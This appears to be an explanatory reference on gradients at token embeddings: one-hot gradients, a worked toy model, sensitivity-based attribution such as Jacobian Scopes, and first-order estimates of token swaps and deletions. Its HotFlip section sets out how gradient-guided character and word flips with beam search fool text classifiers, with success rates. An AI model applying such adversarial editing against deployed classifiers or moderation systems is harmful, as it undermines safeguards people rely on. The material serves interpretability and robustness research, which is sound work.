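# What gradients at token embeddings say about changes to a text

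## Tokens, embeddings and the gradient

A language model converts a text into vectors and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all of that computation is smooth, so we can differentiate an output of the model with respect to its input vectors. Researchers use these derivatives to find out which words a prediction depends on, and attackers use them to look for small edits that make a model fail. Both uses are difficult because derivatives describe the effect of very small changes, while a text can only change in discrete steps, such as replacing one word with another.

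### From a token to a vector

A token is the unit of text that a model reads, usually a word or a fragment of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits a text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that list. The number only distinguishes one token from the others, and its value has no meaning of its own, as Boué (2025) remarks in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, a hand derivation of the derivatives in a small GPT-like network.

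The model therefore begins by replacing each number with an embedding, a vector that represents the token and whose coordinates the model learned in training. The embeddings of all the tokens, stacked as rows, form the embedding matrix $E$. This matrix is large and, in current models, much taller than it is wide. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 163,840 tokens and 7,168 coordinates per vector for a model with 688 billion parameters. The ratio of tokens to coordinates can be higher in smaller models. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) gives 248,320 tokens and 2,560 coordinates for Qwen3.5-4B, and 201,088 tokens and 2,880 coordinates for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

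Fetching a row from a table by its number is not an operation that one can differentiate, as *Typhoon* (2023) notes in setting out a training method for text models. The usual remedy is to write the same step as a multiplication. A one-hot vector $x$ is as long as the vocabulary, with 1 at the token's own entry and 0 everywhere else. If $E_w$ is the row for token $w$, the embedding is

$$e = E^{\top}x = \sum_w x_w E_w .$$

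With a one-hot $x$, every term of the sum except one is zero, and the product is the row that the lookup would have returned. The formula also works when the entries of $x$ are not 0 and 1. It is linear, so the average of two one-hot vectors gives the average of their embeddings. Allowing such values makes differentiation possible, but it also causes problems, because an $x$ with two entries of one half is not a token.

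### The score and its gradient

For each position in a text, a model produces one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A gradient needs a single number to differentiate, so whoever computes one must first choose a score. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) stress in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for explaining text models, that an explanation of this kind covers one output at one step, so a longer output needs a new explanation for each step. One can also add up the steps, as *ABLE* (2026) does for multiple-choice questions by using the total log-probability of all the tokens in an answer option as its score.

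The choice between logit and log-probability gradients matters because two models with identical predictions can have different logit gradients. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Kadav and colleagues use this property by subtracting the same vector from every row of a model's output matrix, which can change every logit without changing any probability. The subtraction can therefore change the gradient of a logit but not the gradient of a log-probability.

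The embedding gradient $g$ at a given position is the list of derivatives of a score $s$ with respect to the coordinates of that position's embedding. A backward pass computes it by applying the chain rule from the score back through the layers to the input. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jacobian Scopes* that one backward pass gives the gradient of a single score at every input position, whereas differentiating the model's whole final vector would take one pass for each of its coordinates.

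This gradient differs from the one used in training, although most of the computation is the same. In training, the optimiser adds up the gradients from all the positions where a token occurs and adjusts that token's row of $E$. Studies such as *Context Staircase* (2026) track how the embeddings change as a result. Here all the weights, including $E$, stay fixed, and only the vector at one position in one text varies. Two occurrences of a token in a text have the same embedding but can have different gradients, because their positions and surroundings differ.

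The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector follows from the embedding gradient at almost no cost. Raising the entry $x_w$ by a small amount adds that amount of $E_w$ to the embedding, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_w} = \sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_k}\,\frac{\partial e_k}{\partial x_w} = \sum_k g_k E_{wk} = E_w \cdot g .$$

For the whole vocabulary, this is $\nabla_x s = E g$, the embedding matrix times the embedding gradient. Boué obtains the same product, transposed because he writes tokens as rows. He explains that most treatments drop it because the input text is fixed in training, so the backward pass can stop at the embeddings. His reasons for keeping the extra step are adversarial attacks and attribution, which means assigning a prediction to parts of the input.

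In A.X K2 that step turns 7,168 derivatives into 163,840 numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that do not occur in the text. In Qwen3.5-4B it produces 97 numbers per derivative. The step adds no information about the score, because it only multiplies $g$ by a matrix that is the same for every text. The geometry of the embeddings also restricts the numbers, so two tokens with nearly the same embedding must get nearly the same number for any text and any score.

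### A toy model

The rest of this reference uses a model small enough to check by hand. Its input is a single token from a vocabulary of four, and each token's embedding has two coordinates, $e_1$ and $e_2$. Its score is $\tanh(e_1 + e_2)$, which we can think of as an estimate of how favourable a film review is. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, steeply around zero and more gently towards either end.

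Suppose the text is "good", with the embedding (1.5, 0.5). The coordinates add up to 2, so the score is tanh 2 = 0.964. The slope of tanh is 1 minus the square of its value, which here is 1 − 0.964² = 0.0707. Since the score depends only on the sum of the coordinates, both derivatives equal that slope, and the embedding gradient is (0.0707, 0.0707). The dot products of this gradient with the rows of the embedding matrix give the one-hot gradient.

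| Token | Embedding | One-hot gradient at "good" |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.141 |
| fine | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.071 |
| film | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| bad | (−1.5, −0.5) | −0.141 |

All four numbers come from two derivatives. The embedding of "bad" is the embedding of "good" with the signs reversed, so the entries for these two tokens would be equal in size and opposite in sign under any smooth score.

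In the last column, the 0 for "film" is the rate at which the score changes as one adds a small multiple of the embedding of "film" to that of "good", without removing any of the latter. A swap would also remove the embedding of "good", and the discussion of swap effects covers how to account for that. The entry for "good" itself is the rate at which the score changes as its embedding grows longer without changing direction. Practitioners call this number gradient times input, the dot product of a token's embedding with its embedding gradient. *ABLE* computes it under that name using embeddings, and *Typhoon* computes it for a training loss using one-hot vectors, as the derivative with respect to the entry for the token that is present.

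### Texts and the vectors around them

Two functions are easy to confuse here. The first takes a text and returns a score. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and texts of length $L$, it has $V^L$ possible inputs. That number can be enormous (about $10^{52}$ for ten tokens of A.X K2's vocabulary), but it is finite, and nothing lies between one text and the next. A derivative is a limit taken over ever closer inputs, so this function has no derivative. In the toy model, this function consists of four tokens and their four scores.

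The gradient belongs to the second function, which accepts any vectors of the right length. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) calls the finite set of vectors that stand for tokens the "space of valid embeddings". It observes that nothing in a transformer, the network design behind most language models, requires inputs to come from that set. A pretrained model can take a vector halfway between those of two tokens and compute an output, with no change to its weights. Whether that output has any bearing on text is disputed.

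The two functions agree wherever the vectors are embeddings of tokens, but the first does not determine the second. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) make the same point about probability distributions over discrete data in *Oops I Took A Gradient*. Many of these distributions are written and programmed as smooth functions but evaluated "only on a discrete subset of their domain", and many smooth functions may correspond to the same discrete distribution.

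The toy model shows how much the gradient can change while the scores stay the same. All four of its embeddings have a second coordinate of 0.5 or −0.5, so the expression $e_2^2 - 0.25$ is zero at every one of them. Adding it to the score leaves the scores of all four texts unchanged, but it changes the gradient at "good" from (0.0707, 0.0707) to (0.0707, 1.0707). Running the two models on text therefore can't distinguish them. A real language model's weights define one particular smooth function, so its gradient is unambiguous. But as Marro and colleagues point out, the model was not trained on most of the vectors between tokens.

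Moving from one token to another in a continuous way shows where those vectors lie. Take the one-hot vector for "good" and lower its entry from 1 to 0 while raising the entry for "film" from 0 to 1 at the same pace. Because the embedding is linear in the one-hot vector, it travels along the straight line from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5):

$$e(t) = (1-t)\,E_{\text{good}} + t\,E_{\text{film}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

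Halfway between "good" and "film", the embedding is (1, 0), which belongs to no token. Only the two ends of the line correspond to text, and the midpoint does not represent a word with an intermediate meaning. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that generate text by gradually removing noise from embeddings, where a small displacement matches no well-defined change of symbols.

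In the toy model, the token nearest to "good" is "fine", which is a full unit away, so no text lies a small step from "good". The literature contains four answers to what we can then conclude about texts from the values 0.141, 0.071, 0 and −0.141.

One approach treats the gradient only as a measure of how strongly the score responds to a tiny push on a token's vector, and Liu and colleagues build their influence scores on that reading. A second, used in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a method for finding edits that fool a text classifier, multiplies the gradient by the whole displacement from one token to another to estimate the effect of the swap. A third adds up gradients along a path from a neutral starting vector, since the gradient at the actual text may be small only because the score has flattened out there. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026)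 does this, starting from the embedding of a mask token. A fourth uses the gradient only to choose which edits to try, then runs the model on the edited input. Similarly, Grathwohl and colleagues' sampler uses the gradient to propose a change but accepts or rejects it using the function's actual value at the new point.

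## The gradient as a measure of sensitivity

The most cautious way to read an embedding gradient is as a derivative and nothing more. This reading is true by definition for any smooth model, so it needs no assumption about how the score behaves further from the current embedding. It also doesn't require choosing a replacement token or a baseline. Computing the gradient takes little time. In one translation example that Liu and colleagues timed, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, less than half as long as the forward pass.

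### From pixels to tokens

The interpretation of gradients as a measure of sensitivity comes from work on images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score for a class of object. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The paper also explains that the size of the derivative shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the paper uses the largest in absolute value.

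Researchers soon applied the idea to text, which *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) traces to work from 2014 and 2016. A token has thousands of derivatives, compared with three for a pixel, so one again needs a rule for combining them into a single number. The toolkit described in *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) uses the length of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In one demonstration, the model BERT predicted a hidden word in a sentence about someone rushing to the emergency room to see "her patient". Its top prediction was "nurse", and the gradients were large at "her" and "emergency".

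Lopardo and colleagues compare the gradient's length with its mean and with the sum of its absolute values, and show that these measures can give different explanations of the same prediction. For example, a gradient of (1, −1) has a mean of 0 but a length of 1.41. The length is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token counts for or against an output. When they tested a sentiment classifier, all the methods marked the word "questionable" as important, but gradient times input was the only gradient method that showed it counted against a positive verdict.

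The move to text also affected whether one could actually make the small change that a gradient describes. In Simonyan and colleagues' work on images, one could, because an image with a slightly brighter pixel is still an image. A slightly altered token vector, however, is usually not the vector of any token.

### Why the length

The length of the gradient has an exact meaning, which Liu and colleagues derive. Let $g$ be the embedding gradient at one position and $\delta$ a small push on that position's embedding $e$. To first order,

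$$s(e+\delta) - s(e) \approx g\cdot\delta = \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the push and the gradient. Suppose the push may have any direction but no length greater than $\varepsilon$. The cosine is at most 1, so the change is at most $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$, and a push of length $\varepsilon$ straight along the gradient reaches that limit. The gradient's length is therefore the largest first-order change in the score per unit of push.

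In the toy model, the gradient at "good" is (0.0707, 0.0707), which has a length of 0.1. A push of length 0.01 raises the score by about 0.001 if it increases both coordinates equally. If it raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount, the score does not change.

Most directions are closer to the second case. For a push in a random direction, the root-mean-square change is $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, that is one sixty-fourth of the maximum. The ranking of tokens stays the same because the same factor applies at every position. A token with twice the gradient length is twice as sensitive to both the worst push and a typical one. Both comparisons rely on the assumption that a push of a given length means the same thing everywhere in embedding space, and the length itself depends on the coordinates used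 for the embeddings.

### Jacobian Scopes

This kind of gradient explains one number, but a language model produces a distribution over its whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues developed Jacobian Scopes so that users can choose which aspect of that distribution to explain.

They start with the vector $y$ that the model computes at the last position. The model multiplies $y$ by the output matrix $W$, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get the logits. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial y/\partial e_t$ contains the derivative of every coordinate of $y$ with respect to every coordinate of $e_t$, the embedding at position $t$. A small change $\delta$ to that embedding changes $y$ by about $J_t\delta$.

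One rarely needs the full table. It is enough to pick a direction $v$ in the space of $y$ that stands for the property of interest, and ask how far the push moves $y$ along it. The answer is $v^{\top}J_t\delta$, and the row vector $v^{\top}J_t$ is called the vector-Jacobian product. It is simply the gradient of the number $v\cdot y$ with $v$ held fixed, so one backward pass yields it for all positions. The influence score of token $t$ is its length:

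$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top}J_t\rVert .$$

By the argument above, this is the furthest a push of unit size could move $y$ along $v$ if the model were linear. The three Scopes differ only in $v$.

Semantic Scope sets $v$ to the row of $W$ for a chosen output token, so $v\cdot y$ is that token's logit and the score is the length of that logit's gradient. In an example with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the word "Columbia" had the most influence on the prediction that a person was "liberal", and "the South" had the most influence on the prediction "conservative".

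A single logit is a poor target when many next words would be acceptable, as often happens in translation. It is then better to measure how much a push changes the whole distribution over next words, usually with the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ is the distribution before the push and $q$ is the distribution after it. The divergence is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

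The gradient of the divergence between the original output distribution $p$ and the changed distribution $q$ is zero at the actual input for every token, however important. Since $p$ is fixed, the derivative is $-\sum_i (p_i/q_i)\,\partial q_i$. At the actual input $q$ equals $p$, so every ratio is 1 and the derivative is minus the derivative of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. For small pushes away from the input, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the push. With two possible outputs, for example, moving the first output's probability from 0.80 to 0.81 gives a divergence of 0.00032, while moving it twice as far, to 0.82, gives 0.00132, about four times as much.

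Fisher Scope therefore works with the quadratic term, which is

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}J_t^{\top}F J_t\,\delta, \qquad F = W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W .$$

When $y$ moves by a small amount, the Fisher information matrix $F$ gives the variance of the resulting changes in the logits, weighted by the current probabilities. If all logits rise equally, this variance is zero, so the subtraction that Kadav and colleagues use leaves Fisher scores unchanged, though it can change Semantic Scope's scores.

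Second derivatives of a deep network normally take a lot of computation, but this formula doesn't need them because the full expression multiplies them by the first derivative of the divergence, which is zero. The formula is therefore exact to second order even though it uses only $J_t$, and one can compute $F$ directly from $W$ and the predicted probabilities. Fisher Scope then takes $v$ to be the leading eigenvector of $F$, the direction in which a small movement of $y$ changes the distribution most. Keeping only this direction discards information. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, it accounts on average for about 37% of the total sensitivity in $F$, and the top ten directions account for about 65%.

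**Confidence.** Temperature Scope takes $v$ to be $y$ scaled to length 1, so the score measures how much a push can lengthen $y$. If $y$ lengthens without changing direction, all logits grow in proportion and the distribution becomes sharper. For example, if two tokens have logits 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.73, and tripling the logits raises it to 0.95. Liu and colleagues prove that such lengthening always lowers entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. But a real push also changes the direction of $y$, and the score does not capture any effect this has on entropy. Liu and colleagues recommend this version for forecasting series of numbers. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic series, the earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one had the highest scores.

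### How far away the other tokens are

All of these scores describe changes to embeddings that don't correspond to any text. But someone who wants to know why a model wrote "conservative" usually wants to know what it would have written if the prompt had said something else. How serious this mismatch is depends on how far apart the token embeddings are.

*LLaCO* (2026), a paper on generating text by removing noise from embeddings, includes measurements for eight open models. Excluding special tokens, it sampled 4,096 tokens from each model and found the closest other token to each by cosine, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times that length apart, and the distances below are calculated from this formula.

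| Model | Cosine to nearest token, median | Distance, in vector lengths | Cosine exceeded by only 1% of tokens | Distance, in vector lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 1.26 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.32 | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 0.34 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.48 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are 1.41 times that length apart, so the nearest neighbour of a typical Qwen3-8B token is almost as far away as an unrelated token. Embeddings differ in length, which can bring a neighbour closer, but never closer than the token's own length times the sine of the angle between them. For the median token, the distance is still at least 0.98 times its length in Qwen3-8B and 0.95 times in Llama. Moving an embedding to that of another token therefore takes roughly as large a change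 as setting it to zero.

The pushes that researchers study are far smaller than a token swap. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which examines whether findings about a model's workings at one input hold in a small region around it, allows each coordinate to move by 0.001 or 0.002. It uses BERT-tiny, a very small model. The closest two of the model's 30,522 tokens differ by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differ most, and the median token differs from its nearest neighbour by 0.106 on the same measure. So even the smallest swap is 30 times larger than a push of 0.001, and a typical one is about 100 times larger. The paper therefore claims its results only for continuous perturbations, not for word substitutions.

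Direction is also a problem, because the push that changes the score most points along the gradient, and there may be no token near that line. Random pushes have the same problem. *LLaCO* calculates that, for an idealised vocabulary of about 130,000 perpendicular embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, random noise must be about 14 times as long as an embedding before the result has an even chance of being closer in direction to another token than to the original.

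Some tokens do have close neighbours. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples the same word with and without a leading space, and certain special tokens. It adds that only a small fraction of substitutions have a negligible effect on the output. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports that the replacements that shift a sentence's embeddings least are mostly punctuation marks and numbers. So the substitutions closest to a small change in the embedding are seldom the ones people want explained.

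The toy model shows that a change in score can exceed the "largest possible change" over such distances, because that limit holds only for small pushes. At "good", the gradient's length of 0.1 suggests that a push of length 1 should change the score by at most 0.1. But the token "fine" is at distance 1 from "good", and its score is 0.762 against 0.964 for "good", a drop of 0.202.

### Sensitivity as a proxy

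Defenders of this reading can accept all of these measurements. Liu and colleagues treat local sensitivity as a proxy for how much the prediction depends on a token, without arguing that a tiny change to an embedding is the same as an edit to the text. They propose to judge the proxy by removing the tokens with the highest scores and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token falls. Their Scopes beat older gradient methods in 10 of 12 such comparisons.

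Ablation is a reasonable test, but an easier one to pass than it may seem. It checks whether the right tokens score highest, so gradients that made every effect look ten times too small would still pass if they kept the tokens in order. The test also removes a token by replacing its embedding with zeros, and the zero vector, like the pushed vector, doesn't correspond to a token, although Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a padding token from the vocabulary. Passing therefore supports using gradient lengths to find the tokens that matter, but it is little evidence that gradients can predict what a particular rewording would do.

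Separate evidence indicates that very small changes to embeddings carry information about a model's behaviour on text. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where a model's reasoning is uncertain. They computed the gradient of the log-probability of an entire response, moved every coordinate of every embedding by 0.0001 in the direction that lowers that log-probability, and ran the model again to see which tokens had become less likely. A second version used random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Text generated from the noisy embeddings stayed coherent and on topic.

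One of their examples is a puzzle about players swapping positions on a football pitch. The model gave the harmless word "At" a probability of only 0.252, because "After" and "Now" would also have worked, and noise barely changed that probability. It gave the incorrect word "left" a probability of 0.773, which noise cut to 0.696 while raising the probability of the correct word, "right". Low probability alone would have flagged "At" instead of "left".

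The pattern also held in 300 faulty answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to mathematics problems. The 10% of steps most sensitive to the gradient-based push included the first mistake 45% of the time, compared with 27% for the best rival method. On factual errors in biographies, however, the method did worse than comparing several sampled answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that such errors may depend only weakly on the preceding text, in which case pushing that text would reveal little. Their results make a good case for measuring how sensitive a prediction is, but they do not show how much each input token influences it, because the push moves all the embeddings at once.

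Liu and colleagues list "linearized causality" first among the limitations of their method. The scores hold only for changes small enough that the model is approximately linear. This is also true of Fisher Scope, which is second-order in the change of the distribution but still treats the network as linear. They place their work closer to other gradient methods than to experiments that intervene on a model, such as activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another prompt. On that description, a high influence score is a reason to suspect that a token matters, but it doesn't establish how large the effect of changing the token would be.

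## The gradient as an estimate of what a token swap would do

The length of an embedding gradient cannot predict what an edit would do, if only because it doesn't depend on the replacement token. Once the replacement is known, the swap moves the embedding at one position by a known vector, and the dot product of that vector with the gradient predicts the change in score. This prediction would be exact if the score were linear over the whole distance. People who use gradients this way are interested in edits that someone could actually type. Wallace and colleagues use the method to find out how a prediction would change if certain words in the text were replaced. In a variant, they look for the swap that would produce a prediction chosen in advance.

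### The swap formula

Let $v$ be the token now at some position, $w$ a possible replacement and $g$ the embedding gradient at that position. With every other position fixed, a Taylor expansion of the score around the current embedding gives

$$s(E_w) = s(E_v) + (E_w - E_v)\cdot g + \text{terms of second and higher order}.$$

The first-order estimate of the swap effect leaves out the higher terms:

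$$s(E_w) - s(E_v) \approx (E_w - E_v)\cdot g .$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives $E_w\cdot g - E_v\cdot g$. Each entry of the one-hot gradient is the dot product of a token's embedding with $g$, so the estimate is also the difference between two of those entries:

$$(E_w - E_v)\cdot g = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_w} - \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_v} .$$

Madsen and colleagues write the estimate in the second form, with a model's loss as the score, and Wallace and colleagues work with embeddings, but both get the same numbers.

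One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of every swap at every position. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* applies the same formula to RNA, where it covers all $3L$ single mutations of a molecule with $L$ nucleotides. Computing the effects exactly would take one run of the model per mutation. That may be practical for a short molecule, but a text of 100 tokens from A.X K2's vocabulary has about 16 million single swaps.

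A single entry of the one-hot gradient describes the effect of adding some of the new token without removing the old one, so it is not the effect of a swap. This addition makes the entries of the one-hot vector sum to more than 1, but they sum to exactly 1 for any text and any point on the straight line between two texts.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo studied this problem in networks that take DNA as input (*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, 2023). Each position in a training sequence is a vector whose non-negative entries add up to 1, and such vectors form a simplex. Training therefore doesn't constrain how the score changes when all the entries at a position rise together. In the networks they examined, the gradient pointed more than 30 degrees away from the simplex at 20–40% of the positions in a sequence. They removed the component pointing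 off the simplex by subtracting the mean of the gradient's entries at each position from every entry there. This made the gradient maps noticeably more accurate on synthetic sequences, where they knew which patterns mattered.

A swap estimate doesn't need this correction because it is the difference between two entries at the same position. The arbitrary component adds the same number to every entry at that position, so it cancels.

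The old token's term, $E_v\cdot g$, is the same for every candidate at a given position, so one can ignore it when choosing the best replacement there and take the token with the largest one-hot entry. Comparing swaps at different positions requires the term, because the old tokens differ. Suppose the largest entry is 0.9 at one position, where the old token's entry is 0.8, and 0.5 at another, where the old token's entry is −0.2. The predicted gain is 0.1 at the first position and 0.7 at the second. One also needs the term to tell whether any swap would raise the score. At "good" in the toy model, the largest entry is 0.141 and belongs to "good" itself, so the formula predicts that every replacement lowers the score.

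### Swaps in the toy model

That prediction is correct, but the sizes of the predicted changes are far off.

| Swap from "good" to | Displacement | First-order estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (−1, 0) | −0.071 | −0.202 |
| film | (−1, −1) | −0.141 | −0.964 |
| bad | (−3, −1) | −0.283 | −1.928 |

Each estimate is the dot product of the displacement and the gradient (0.0707, 0.0707). The estimates rank the three swaps correctly, but the true drop is 2.9 times the estimate for "fine" and 6.8 times the estimate for the other two. The estimates are too small because tanh is nearly flat at "good", where the gradient is taken, and each swap moves the embedding into a steeper part.

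The estimate puts replacements in the right order here because this model's score always rises with the sum of the two coordinates, and the estimate is proportional to the change in that sum. The order isn't guaranteed to be right for a deep network.

The estimate can also be too large. At "film" the coordinates add up to 0, where tanh is steepest, and the gradient is (1, 1). The estimate for replacing "film" with "good" is therefore 2, while the true change is 0.964. The true effects of a swap and its reverse always add up to zero, but here the two estimates are 2 and −0.141. Running the formula in both directions is a simple way to catch some failures of local linearity, though it requires a second forward and backward pass.

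### HotFlip

Ebrahimi and colleagues built their attack on this estimate. Their main target was a news classifier that takes in text one character at a time, so the tokens are characters and the vocabulary is an alphabet. The attacker wants to raise the score, which is the classifier's loss $J$ on the correct label.

They represent each possible edit as a vector with the same shape as the one-hot input. For a flip from character $a$ to character $b$, the vector has −1 at the entry for $a$, 1 at the entry for $b$ and 0 everywhere else, including all other positions. Adding it to the one-hot input gives exactly the one-hot input of the edited text. The vector therefore represents the complete edit, not a small step towards it. Its dot product with the gradient is

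$$\nabla_x J\cdot(\ldots,-1,\ldots,1,\ldots) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a},$$

which is the swap formula again. After one forward and one backward pass, the attacker compares these differences for all positions and characters and picks the largest. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to turn a story about the Soweto township from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

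Many texts need more than one flip, so Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising sequences of edits at each step. After every flip they compute a new gradient at the edited text and add the next flip's estimate to the running total, so each estimate only has to be accurate for one flip. A search for $r$ flips takes on the order of $br$ forward and $br$ backward passes. Computing every loss exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

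Beam width can make a large difference. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, used HotFlip against a classifier of toxic comments and counted the flips needed to change its classification. The average was 13.8 when they kept one sequence at a time, 4.6 with five and 4.5 with ten, compared with 56 for random flips. The gradient clearly helps to find damaging edits, but Gil and colleagues warn that its estimates may be wrong. They also tried a slower version that runs the classifier on many of the candidates. Madsen and colleagues add that a search that makes one change at a time can miss combinations such as a double negative.

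Insertions and deletions do not fit the formula directly, because they move other characters. The classifier gives each word a fixed number of slots, with padding at the end, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion or deletion as a chain of flips within the word. Deleting the "o" from "actor" changes the fourth slot from "o" to "r" and the fifth from "r" to padding. Inserting an exclamation mark to make "pas!t" changes the fourth slot from "t" to "!" and the fifth from padding to "t".

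The first-order estimate for the whole chain is the sum of the estimates for its flips. A chain of $N$ flips has a vector of length $\sqrt{2N}$, and Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the sum by that length before they compare edits. Cutting the first letter of "ships" takes five flips, so they divide its total by 3.16, compared with 1.41 for a single flip. This keeps long chains from ranking highest just because they have more terms. The result estimates the change in loss per unit of distance rather than the total change.

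With a beam size of ten and changes to at most 10% of a text's characters, the attack made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared two ways of training a more robust classifier. They trained one classifier on texts containing HotFlip's flips and another on texts whose character embeddings they had pushed slightly in harmful directions. HotFlip then succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary classifier, 87% against the one trained on pushes, and 69% against the one trained on flips. The test favours training on flips, because the attack used the same kind of edit. Still, training on small pushes gave this classifier only modest protection against real edits.

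### From characters to words and reasoning traces

HotFlip also works on words, using derivatives with respect to one-hot word vectors, but a changed word is much more likely than a changed character to alter the meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier's verdict should change. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". Under these rules, they found only 41 successful attacks with one or two flips, 2% of the sentences the classifier had got right.

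The cosine rule would exclude nearly every swap in Qwen3-8B, whose tokens seldom have close neighbours. Without such limits, a swap can change a model's output but make no sense. Wallace and colleagues showed that changing "I would recommend it to anyone!" to "I would recommend it to inadequate!" changed a sentiment model's prediction from positive to negative.

The formula is still in use. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, wanted to stop outsiders from training a small "student" model on the written reasoning of a larger one. One of their methods looks for token swaps in the reasoning that would make the student learn badly. For a token $r$ in the text and a candidate $w$, they estimate the change in the student's test loss as

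$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \big[\text{Embed}(w) - \text{Embed}(r)\big]^{\top}\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L},$$

where $e$ is the embedding of $r$. They choose the position and token with the largest estimate, make the swap and repeat until they have changed 30 tokens.

This method did little harm to the students. Ma and colleagues suspect that 30 swaps were too few, since another of their methods changed more than 100 tokens per text on average. That is plausible, but poor estimates could have produced the same result. The gradients also came from a stand-in student, Qwen2.5-3B, because in practice the defender does not know which model the outsider will train.

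### Deletion

People who want to know how much a word contributes to a prediction often ask what would happen without it. Deleting the word leaves no new token to put into the swap formula, so one has to choose a vector $e_\varnothing$ to represent "nothing here". The estimate is then $(e_\varnothing - E_v)\cdot g$, which depends on the vector chosen.

The simplest replacement is the zero vector. The estimate becomes $-E_v\cdot g$, which is gradient times input with the sign reversed. Gradient times input is therefore also the predicted drop in score from replacing a token's embedding with zeros. For "good" in the toy model, the predicted change is −0.141, while the true change is −0.964 because the score at the zero vector is 0.

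Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, derive gradient times input in this way. They have a language model judge whether an answer meets some criterion, and they want to divide the resulting reward among the answer's tokens. Their score $F$ is the log-probability of the judge's verdict. Setting the embeddings of all $T$ answer tokens to zero at once gives, to first order,

$$F(e_1,\ldots,e_T) - F(0,\ldots,0) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\cdot e_t ,$$

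and each term of the sum becomes one token's contribution. Zhang and colleagues note that one could measure from some other baseline and say that they use zeros for simplicity.

The equation requires a stronger assumption than the single-token estimate, because the score must be linear all the way from the full answer to one with no content. The separate effects must also add up to the joint effect, which they may not do in a real model. If either of two sentences in an answer would satisfy the judge, removing one may have no effect even though removing both changes the verdict.

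A second option is the embedding of a real token that carries little meaning, such as a mask or padding token. Suppose the toy model had a padding token with the embedding (0, −0.5). The predicted effect of replacing "good" with it would be −0.177, compared with −0.141 for the zero vector, and the true effect would be −1.426.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, apply this approach to a reward model that grades mathematical reasoning step by step. They define a token's influence as the change in the reward when the padding token replaces it. Computing this exactly would take a separate run for every token, so they use the first-order estimate. They then give a larger share of each step's reward or penalty to the tokens with the largest estimates, regardless of sign.

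They also tested several versions of $e_\varnothing$ by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the resulting rewards and averaging its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Vector that stands for "nothing" | Accuracy after training, % |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Mean of all embeddings | 52.5 |
| Zero vector | 51.4 |
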